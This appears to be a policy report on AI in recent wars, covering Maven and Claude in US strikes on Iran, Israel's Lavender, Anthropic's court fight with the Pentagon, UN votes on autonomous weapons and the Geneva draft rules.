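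The larger numbers measure what the software can process. According to Rudaw, the Washington Post reported that adding language models had raised Maven's rate from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000, about 15 times as many as US forces struck on an average day. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing 1,000 targets had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 but took one person two weeks in 2026. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about ten minutes. This is a seller's claim about preparing targets, and other officers may have spent longer approving them. Ten minutes is still the closest public estimate of human attention per target, and it is far more than the 20 seconds officers described in Gaza.

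On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare reports a preliminary finding by Central Command that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed people. Both could be true, since software that works from an old map repeats its mistakes, and an officer who checks the result against the same map will not notice them, however long the check takes.

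### Did the United States copy Israel?

The American system, Maven, resembles the Gospel and Lavender in that software proposes targets, a person approves them and the army strikes faster. But Maven is six years older than the war in Gaza. Al-Monitor (2026) describes how it grew from an experiment in searching drone footage into a battle management system. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also finds that the underlying principles are not new in either the American or the Israeli military. Both armies had large amounts of surveillance data and wanted to act on it quickly, which is enough to explain why their tools are similar.

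The targets also seem to have differed. Lavender rated people, whereas the White House's total of 13,000 for Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. These three groups make up about 38% of the total, and most were presumably places or equipment. The rest could include many individuals, and Maven can list senior commanders, but there is no public evidence that it rated a whole population.

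The United States may still have borrowed procedures from Israel. Claude was added to Maven several months after journalists exposed Lavender, and American and Israeli forces attacked Iran in the same war, so their officers could easily have compared methods. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026) found no report confirming that Israel used AI directly in those strikes. No proof of copying has come to light, such as an American manual that cites Israeli experience or officers who say that Israelis taught them a particular check. Parallel development is therefore the better explanation for the tool, while the origin of the approval procedure remains unknown.

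No American official appears to have defended the strikes by citing Gaza as a precedent. Like the IDF, the Pentagon has not publicly argued that a quick glance at a target is enough human review, which suggests that both still expect critics to judge them by whether a person actually made the decision. If the Pentagon disclosed that its reviewers spent seconds on each target and called this lawful, that would be much stronger evidence of a permissive norm than any similarity between the programs.

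### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Suppliers can spread limits as well as tools by putting the same restrictions in every customer's contract. Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its work for the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. Neither limit clearly covered the reported use in Iran, where a person was supposed to approve each target.

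Microsoft could switch off services to Israel's defence ministry because they ran on its cloud, whereas Anthropic hands over a finished model. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model once it is in use or shut it down, so the two limits depended on the Pentagon keeping to the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the people who wrote existing laws had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes on Iran, President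 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to phase Claude out.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them must decide how to fight. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong reason for an army to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. Two courts have disagreed on whether this reason also justified treating Anthropic as a security risk.

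| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on almost all claims | The Pentagon won 2–1 |
| Security risk | Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk |
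| Constitution | The government punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process | Hegseth stayed within constitutional limits |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) is the source for the appeals court's wording on risk, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the rest of the ruling. Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the exclusion that the appeals court upheld, because the cases concern separate designations under different laws. After the August ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

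On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the September decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, since the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

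Neither court had to decide whether software may lawfully choose human targets, and the Pentagon's demand does not prove that it planned to use Claude that way. The dispute is better evidence about who can limit the military's use of AI. Klare reports that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive it of the technology. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei, a competitor, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

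In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When a supplier accepts that wording, the role humans must play is left to existing law, which is vague about it. Allied governments could still write stricter terms into their own contracts with the same companies.

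## How the warring states and their suppliers voted at the United Nations

A government that fights with AI, or sells it to others, has a reason to vote against limits on it. The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Russia opposed the resolution from the start, and Israel and the United States joined Russia in voting against it in 2025. Ukraine abstained in 2024 and did not vote when the First Committee took up the subject in 2025. The wars are the best explanation only for Ukraine's record.

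The Assembly's First Committee approved the first resolution on 1 November 2023, after all four wars had begun. The votes can therefore show whether a government changed its position as a war went on, but not whether the war led to its original position.

### What the Assembly asked for, and how many agreed

The First Committee votes on each draft about a month before the plenary, the full Assembly. The main request changed every year:

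- In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of governments and others and report back, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.
- In 2024 it arranged talks in New York that were open to every state, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes.
- In 2025 it called on the parties to the CCW to finish the draft elements they were negotiating in Geneva, "with a view to future negotiations".

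The campaigners regarded the 2025 resolution as modest. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* presents it as a way to support the Geneva experts.

The table gives the result of each vote. "Not voting" is the number of UN members (193) minus the votes and abstentions. The last column is the share of states taking part that voted in favour.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Not voting | Share in favour |
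|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 93% |
| Plenary, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 91% |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 91% |
| Plenary, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 90% |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 | 92% |
| Plenary, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 93% |

Support has hardly moved in two years. The number of yes votes goes up and down mainly because delegations miss votes. In 2024, for example, it rose from 161 in the First Committee to 166 in the General Assembly, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 yes votes in the First Committee in October 2026. That is seven more than in 2025, but 24 states did not vote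 that year, so better attendance could account for the whole increase. The total does not show how any particular country voted.

The number of states making firmer commitments has grown faster. In September 2025 Brazil told the Geneva experts, on behalf of 42 countries, that their draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later more than 70 states took that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That is more than half of the CCW's 128 parties but less than half of the states that vote for the Assembly's resolution.

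### The nine states

The next table covers the main states that fought in the four wars or supplied weapons for them. The votes from November 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which names every state that took part. The other votes come from lists of opponents and abstainers, such as those in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, so a state on neither list may have voted for the resolution or not voted at all. The last column covers a separate resolution, on AI in the military domain.

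| State | Autonomous weapons: First Committee, 2023 | Autonomous weapons: First Committee, 2025 | Autonomous weapons: plenary, 2025 | Military AI: plenary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | For or not voting | Not voting | For or not voting | Co-sponsor |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Against | Against |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Co-sponsor |
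| Azerbaijan | For or not voting | Not voting | For or not voting | For or not voting |
| Armenia | For or not voting | For | For or not voting | Co-sponsor |
| Libya | For or not voting | For | For or not voting | For or not voting |
| United States | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

In the 2024 vote, Ukraine and Israel abstained, the United States voted in favour and Russia voted against. The State of Palestine is missing because, as a UN observer, it cannot vote.

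Armenia and Libya, where drones struck local forces in 2020, both voted for the 2025 resolution. Their votes are very weak evidence that being attacked made them want limits, because 92% of the states that took part voted yes, and most of those states have never been attacked by armed drones.

Supplying weapons does not predict a state's vote very well either. None of the four big suppliers in the table (Türkiye, Israel, the United States and Iran) voted for the 2025 resolution, but Britain, France and Germany, which have armed Ukraine, all did.

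A missing vote is the hardest to interpret. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Tonga and Venezuela among the 21 original sponsors of the 2025 draft, but neither appears in the committee's roll-call. Their absence is unlikely to signal opposition, since they sponsored the text. A country may miss a vote because its delegation is short of staff, or because it has lost its vote by falling too far behind on its UN dues.

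### Why Ukraine did not vote

Ukraine's absence from the First Committee's votes on autonomous weapons on 6 November 2025 looks deliberate, because it voted on other drafts at both of the committee's meetings that day. It missed the vote on the autonomous weapons draft as a whole and the separate votes on at least nine of its paragraphs. Ukraine does not usually avoid taking a public position on disarmament texts. In the December plenary, it was the only state to abstain on a resolution about an arms race in outer space and one of three to oppose another on confidence-building in space.

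Azerbaijan's absence is less telling because, although it too voted on other drafts that day, it seems to have taken part irregularly. On the military AI draft, for instance, it voted for the first introductory paragraph and then missed the next six votes.

Loyalty to allies does not explain Ukraine's choice. Ukraine abstained in 2024, when the United States voted in favour. In 2025 the United States voted against and 29 of NATO's 32 members, including Ukraine's main European backers, voted in favour, but Ukraine did neither.

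An objection to the forum does not explain Ukraine's position much better. A government that abstained in 2024 because it disliked the plan for talks in New York had a good reason to vote yes in 2025, when the Assembly backed the talks in Geneva. Ukraine still did not vote in the committee, although it is a party to the CCW, where it can block a text.

Ukraine co-sponsored the other resolution, which covered military AI in general. The Netherlands, which introduced it with South Korea, told the committee that the draft proposed a gradual approach and did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. Ukraine therefore supported open-ended discussion but withheld support from a text that pointed towards negotiations on the weapons its companies were developing.

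That makes military need the most likely reason. It fits the digital ministry's statement in its white paper that it did not aim to limit military AI. Not voting also had a diplomatic advantage, because Ukraine would have joined Russia by voting against or Iran by abstaining, and a vote in favour might have been quoted back at it later.

### A test among Ukraine's neighbours

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania all voted for the resolution in 2025, after abstaining in 2024. Their abstentions had made it seem that the war was turning countries that fear a Russian attack against the resolution, as it may have turned Ukraine. The table shows how these four and three other countries in the region voted in the First Committee in 2025, on the whole text and on the three paragraphs that drew the most abstentions.

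| State | Whole text | The three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | For | For all three |
| Latvia | For | Abstained on all three |
| Lithuania | For | Abstained on all three |
| Romania | For | Abstained on all three |
| Poland | Abstained | For one, abstained on two |
| Finland | For | For all three |
| Moldova | For, and sponsored it | For all three |

The threat from Russia had not receded between the two votes. By November 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all given notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty because of it. Yet four of these five governments voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, so fear of Russia alone cannot explain why the Baltic states had abstained a year earlier.

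The change in the resolution's text explains the shift better. In 2024 a yes vote meant supporting talks in New York, where no state has a veto. In 2025 it meant asking the Geneva experts to finish their work under the CCW's consensus rule. India, which has long favoured the CCW as the forum, moved in the same direction, opposing the Assembly's first resolution in 2023 and supporting the third.

The four governments moved from abstaining to voting yes in the same year that the United States moved from yes to no, so they were not following it. They may have been following the European Union, where 26 of the 27 members voted in favour and Poland abstained. The roll-call does not show whether a government liked the new text or no longer wanted to stand apart from its partners.

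This test has a weakness. An Assembly resolution, unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, does not stop governments from using a weapon they want, so they gave up almost nothing by voting yes. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania also withheld support from the three most contested paragraphs, and the war in Ukraine may partly explain this. But Japan and South Korea abstained on two of those paragraphs, so the doubts were not limited to countries bordering Russia or Ukraine. The comparison is imperfect because Japan and South Korea also have dangerous neighbours.

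### Israel and the United States change sides

The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024, while it was arming both Ukraine and Israel. Its government changed before the 2025 vote, when Donald Trump returned to office that January. American delegates then opposed a range of disarmament texts unrelated to AI. They cast the only vote against a First Committee resolution on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which passed by 168 votes to 1. They were also alone in opposing a paragraph about a UN disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific. A worry about losing useful weapons would not explain either vote.

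The wording of the autonomous weapons draft also affected the American vote. The United States voted for at least five of its paragraphs and against four, including those on a treaty and on negotiations. But Britain, France and Australia, which also have advanced armed forces to protect, voted for the same resolution, so the new administration is the main explanation for the change in the American position. The American campaign against Iran, which used AI heavily for targeting, can't have caused the change, because it began more than three months after the committee's vote.

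Israel's reasons are less clear. It abstained in November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, and again in 2024, after journalists had published the officers' accounts of Lavender. If the war alone had turned Israel against the resolution, it would probably have voted against it before 2025. By then, the Assembly was also asking for steps towards negotiations, and the United States had moved into opposition. Israel voted against only two of nine paragraphs and abstained on the other seven. The United States also opposed those two, so the two governments seem to have shared an objection to the move towards negotiations.

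The resolution's wording changed in 2025, the same year the United States stopped supporting it and so gave Israel political cover. The roll-call therefore can't show how much each change affected Israel's vote. Israel had earlier abstained while the United States voted yes, so it was not simply copying its ally before then. If a later American government supports the resolution again, Israel's next vote will help separate the two effects.

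The war in Gaza should matter more for the resolution on military AI, because Lavender and the Gospel recommend targets and are not autonomous weapons. Israel opposed that resolution too. When the First Committee voted separately on seven of its introductory paragraphs, Israel supported two and abstained on five. Since it opposed none of them, its main objection was probably to the operative part, which set up three days of talks in Geneva. Israel already faced intense criticism over its targeting and had little to gain from another meeting on the subject.

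### Russia, Belarus and the choice of forum

Opponents of an Assembly process often say that the subject belongs in Geneva. Belarus used this argument against the military AI resolution in November 2025, saying states should work through existing bodies, including the group of experts on autonomous weapons. Russia objected to the planned talks on military AI, saying that a limited number of countries had repeated well-known positions at the New York consultations in May 2025. It suggested using the UN Disarmament Commission instead, which would cost nothing extra.

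This argument has some merit, because states have split their attention between two cities and small delegations struggle to follow both. But Belarus and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly called on the Geneva group to finish its work. A preference for Geneva cannot explain that vote. The two states more likely object to any commitment to negotiate, wherever the talks take place. The Associated Press reported that Russia's opposition also weakened the outcome of the CCW conference in November 2026, which supports this reading.

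The war in Ukraine's effect on Russia's vote is harder to judge. In 2023, 20 months into the full-scale war, Russia announced that it would vote against the first resolution and four of its paragraphs, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting. The war has given Russia more to lose from limits, especially now that it has probably fielded a drone that picks its own targets, but Russia had already argued against a treaty in the Geneva talks years before the invasion.

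Russia's suppliers did not all vote as it did on the autonomous weapons resolution. Iran, which provided the Shahed design, abstained in every vote the table records for it. In 2025, North Korea voted against the resolution and China abstained.

Türkiye abstained on the 2025 resolution and on all nine paragraphs voted on separately, but co-sponsored the resolution on military AI. This could reflect the interests of an exporter that is happy to discuss responsible use but does not want a treaty covering the Kargu, or equally those of a government waiting to see which side prevails. Türkiye had already abstained in 2023, so the votes are not evidence that its growing drone sales changed its position.

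### The resolution on military AI

The second resolution covers every kind of software that armed forces use, including programs that recommend targets. It passed the First Committee by 163 votes to 5 and the plenary by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions each time. In the plenary, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

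Russia's explanation of its vote comes closer to a legal claim than anything else in these debates. The draft described responsible use of AI as human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. Russia's delegate said these criteria were controversial, lacked general agreement and were "not known to international humanitarian law". Russia, a major user of AI-guided drones, is thus on record as refusing to treat a central human role as an existing legal standard, though it did not say that software may lawfully choose human targets. Israel and the United States, by contrast, have defended their targeting by insisting that a person makes the decision, which gives the standard some support.

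Iran objected on nearly the opposite ground. Its delegate said it would be "premature" to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, applies fully to AI, and that states should study the question first. Iran also defended every country's right to develop new technologies and complained that "responsible application" was ambiguous and selective. Less than four months later, American forces used AI to help choose targets in Iran. Iran can still argue that a particular strike broke the law, since the rules on attacking civilians do not depend on the software used, but it will find it harder to argue that the law already limits how an army may use AI.

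The United States had different objections. It cast the only vote against the second introductory paragraph, on which Russia abstained. According to the Russian delegate, that paragraph asserted that international human rights law applies to military AI. The American vote may have had as much to do with an old dispute over human rights law in wartime as with AI.

The opponents and abstainers do not share a legal view. Russia denies that a human-centred standard exists, Iran questions how far current law applies, and Belarus complained mostly that definitions were missing and the forum was wrong. Their votes could help stop a strict rule of customary law from forming, but they do not establish a permissive one.

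A third vote shows why it is risky to infer too much from a state's opposition. In December 2025 the Assembly called, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Since they had already accepted that principle, they probably objected to the disarmament language around it, or to being told what to do by a body in which most members have no nuclear weapons.

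### How the wars enter the argument

Governments could cite these wars to show that rules are urgently needed, that armies need the technology or that existing law is good enough. The first argument is the most visible. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars had prompted the call for a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the CCW conference in November 2026 that "the nature of warfare is changing" and asked states for clear prohibitions and restrictions.

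This argument's weak point is its evidence. Deen writes of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones", but people still pick the targets for most of the drones in these wars, and the best-documented AI in Gaza is software that recommends targets to officers. A sceptical government can reply that the examples do not fit the proposed rule. Supporters of a treaty would have a stronger case if they cited the Russian V2U, which can much more plausibly be called autonomous, or argued that the step from terminal guidance to target selection is now small.

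Some supporters make a moral argument that does not depend on any war. After voting for the first resolution in 2023, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2025 resolution lists similarly general concerns, such as an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

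Russia told the committee in November 2025 that AI can make weapons much more effective and reduce errors and miscalculations, and that exaggerating the risks was unacceptable. It offered no figures and did not mention Ukraine, where it could have looked for evidence. The claim may be true of some systems, since guidance software probably raises the hit rate. But a higher hit rate does not prevent errors in choosing targets, and the Molniya's software cannot tell a tank from a bus.

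Russia wanted states to analyse how existing international rules apply to weapons that use AI. This seems close to Ukraine's promise to comply with the law without adding limits. Neither government has to explain publicly how it would apply the law to a drone that has lost contact with its pilot.

Belarus and Iran did not cite combat experience either when they explained their votes on military AI. Iran condemned the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025 in the same speech, but while discussing another draft, on compliance with arms control agreements. States that use AI in combat have an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since a delegate who tells the committee that a weapon performed well at the front can expect to be asked who chose its targets.

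## What the Geneva draft rules took from the wars

The consensus rule in Geneva lets a government withhold its consent until other delegations remove wording it dislikes. Russia and the United States did this in September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) finished three years of work on autonomous weapons. The group's final report contains a "set of elements", provisions that states could later put into a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The report is not binding, but it matters because no party to the CCW, including Russia and the United States, blocked it.

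Since 2024 the group had worked from a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It held 30 days of formal meetings in total, according to the record of a preparatory meeting in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is dated the 4th because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

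### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In May 2025 the draft definition covered systems that "select and engage" a target without human intervention. The December 2025 version put the word "identify" back in. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few observers objected, worried that an extra condition would narrow the definition. For example, one drone might identify ten tanks and another might choose one and attack it. The attacking drone would have identified nothing, so its owner could argue that it falls outside the rules, unless the two drones count as one system.

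The adopted definition keeps all three verbs. Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood them. The automatically generated United Nations transcript records two points that decide many cases:

- The test is what a system is capable of doing. The group considered and did not adopt proposals based on the purpose of the design or on the weapon's primary function.
- If the people behind an attack have themselves picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation of vehicles, the system is not making the selection. If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, the definition covers it.

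The capability test is hard to evade because a company cannot exempt its drone by advertising the operator's role. The test also covers weapons whose crews never switch on the autonomous mode.

### From the drafts to the adopted report

The rest of the text changed more than the definition did, mostly in 2026. The table compares the main provisions.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
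| Prohibited systems and uses | Systems that cannot comply with IHL; attacks with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Largely kept |
| Manufacture and transfer | States must not make or transfer systems that cannot comply | Deleted |
| Permitted targets | Military objectives by nature | Deleted |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
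| Reliability | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | Deleted |
| Weapons reviews | States "should" review | States "must" review, within their existing obligations |
| Accountability | People and states remain responsible; states investigate incidents | Kept, partly in shorter form |

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The ICRC attached most importance to the ban on using a system whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", because this turns the general rule against indiscriminate attacks into one a commander can apply. The ban apparently remained in the text, since accounts of the final cuts do not mention it.

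The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on 3 September, the day before the session ended. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implied treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. It did close one loophole, because the paragraph would have let states keep forbidden systems for training and for developing countermeasures.

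The restriction of targets to "military objectives by nature" had disappeared earlier, between December 2025 and July 2026. These are things like tanks, missiles and military radars, which stay military wherever they are. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. A weapon launched at the bus during that time might hit it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. The ICRC asked the experts to restore the restriction and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since such a weapon might not recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted report mentions neither the restriction nor the ban.

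The December draft by the GGE on LAWS listed practical measures on the human role. Commanders would limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of attacks. The system could not significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and somebody had to be able to deactivate it in time or it had to disable itself. On 1 September 2026, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep such measures and to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". By the end of the week, the chair and the Turkish delegate were both using the phrase "control and human judgement". If that is the final wording, a government could argue that software may supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgement. Human Rights Watch, however, reads the adopted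 text as requiring human control as well.

The wording became firmer only on weapons reviews. In December 2025 the draft said states "should" conduct them, whereas Türkiye's closing statement lists them among the provisions that use "must". But the chair had also adjusted the text to allow for differing national obligations. States outside Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye and Israel, can therefore argue that neither the protocol's Article 36 nor the new text requires them to conduct reviews.

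The accountability provisions start from the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The December draft also required states to suppress violations and to have internal procedures for investigating incidents. In September the chair cut one of these paragraphs to its "essence", to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. The removal of the word "traceable" may matter more. Without a record of how the system reached its decision, investigators of a mistaken strike may be left, much as the UN panel was in Libya, with a wreck and no way to tell what the software had done.

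### The last day of the talks

The text the chair circulated on 3 September already had broad support. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum, Brazil said any further dilution would be "untenable", and Belgium said states could not erode it any further. Russia welcomed it as a step in the right direction but wanted more changes.

The next day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The UN had switched off the cameras, and observers from civil society had to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many others. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what went:

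- references to the design and development of the weapons
- international law other than IHL, which includes human rights law
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the last hours of the talks had "substantially diluted" three years of work (Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*). That is fair if the adopted report is compared with the July draft. But the words on reliability had already been missing from the December 2025 text, and the chair put them back in 2026 after some participants complained. On that point, the adopted report is about as weak as the December text was nine months earlier.

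The Post also reported the removal of a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. This would be the most important cut for anyone concerned with Gaza, but the December draft contains no such rule. Its closest provision required a person to assess the legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of the system's targeting functions. Either negotiators added a stricter rule in 2026 and then dropped it, or the newspaper was paraphrasing this provision. In both cases the rule would have applied only to autonomous weapons, so it would not have covered officers approving names on a list.

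Washington's general reason was that IHL already governs how states fight, so guidelines were more suitable than a treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Türkiye supported this view and that the United States formally approached at least six countries about the text. In the meeting, the American delegate presented the remaining work as "a technical exercise" in which the text had to state legal principles accurately and make clear where it went beyond the law. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed under IHL.

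No treaty on the laws of war requires a weapon to be "traceable", so a text that implied otherwise would have been wrong. That justified changing the verb, but not deleting the safeguard, which the experts could have kept as a recommendation. The group's task was to list elements for a possible new instrument, and an instrument that contained only existing law would hardly be worth negotiating.

The governments that had warned against further cuts accepted them within two days. They wanted to negotiate a treaty, and blocking the report would have left them with no agreed text to start from. The United States and Russia would have lost much less if the talks had failed, so their threat to withhold consent was more credible.

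On the last afternoon, Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu, put its own reading of the text on the record. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no legal standard beyond IHL and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. The delegate added that the text did not oblige states to share source code or training data, and that accepting it did not mean recognising its provisions as settled customary law. A lawyer who later cites the report as evidence of what states accept as law will have to deal with this statement.

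### Four systems under the adopted text

The table applies the definition, with the chair's explanation of it, to four systems from the wars.

| System | Covered? | Main duty | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, as the UN panel described it | Yes, if it could "find" targets | Anticipate and limit its effects; exercise human judgement | Whether its software could choose among targets in 2020 |
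| Harop homing on radar | Yes | Limit the area and time of the search | It picks any radar that matches its stored list |
| Lavender-type recommender | No | Existing duties to verify targets and to presume civilian status in case of doubt | A person has to approve before anyone attacks |
| Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance | No, if it can only follow the pilot's target | Existing IHL and weapons review | What it can do after losing that target |

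Under the capability test, whether the Kargu-2 meets the definition depends on what the drone could do, regardless of the mode used in a particular attack. Its abilities in 2020 are still disputed. If it could only fly to coordinates or follow a vehicle that an operator had marked, it falls outside the definition.

If the weapon used in Libya could identify soldiers or trucks by itself, the draft rules would apply to it. They would not forbid using it against retreating troops, because they do not ban targeting people. The user would have to show that the weapon's effects were foreseeable, which would be difficult if UNIDIR was right that its recognition software was likely to fail constantly in such surroundings. The supplier would face fewer restrictions, because the paragraph telling states not to transfer systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law was deleted. That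 provision was the most relevant to Türkiye's role in Libya.

The Harop is the clearest case of the four. Every weapon that strikes on the basis of its sensors needs what *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, calls a target profile, the set of conditions under which the weapon applies force. The Harop's profile in this mode is a radar signal on a stored list. That profile describes a class of targets, and the weapon selects which one to hit. The December draft expressly included systems used only to damage objects, so the Harop would be covered even if nobody were near the radar. "Lethality" was one of the words still in dispute on the final day, according to Le Poidevin. The ICRC's proposed limit on targets would not have stopped such attacks, because a military radar is a military objective by nature.

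It is less clear whether the category covers a Harop when its crew uses the camera to steer it into a tank. Under the chair's reading, the weapon stays in the category because it can also home in on radar without being steered. A government could reply that the attack falls outside the category because the crew chose a specific target. The chair's reading seems closer to the agreed wording. The answer hardly matters for a single attack, since a crew that watches and steers is already exercising control, but under the chair's reading, testing, training and legal review would have to cover the radar-homing mode even if the buyer never planned to use it.

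Lavender falls outside the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon because people approve and carry out each strike. The definition depends on human "intervention" but sets no minimum for it, so an approval after 20 seconds counts as much as one after an hour. If an army connected the same program to armed drones that attacked everyone scored above a threshold, the combination would be an autonomous weapon. If an officer then had to approve each name, it would no longer meet the definition, at least on a literal reading, even if the officer never looked at the evidence. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that do not wait for an officer's approval.

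A Ukrainian FPV drone whose pilot locks onto a truck a few hundred metres away also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, provided that its software can only keep following that truck. If smoke hides the truck for two seconds, the drone selects nothing by flying on or aborting, but it would select a target if it searched the picture for another truck. A software update could add that ability. The December draft called for a new review of any modification with a significant effect on how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. But this applied to "existing" autonomous weapons, which leaves out the most important kind of update, one that turns an ordinary guided drone into an autonomous weapon.

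### The Review Conference of November 2026

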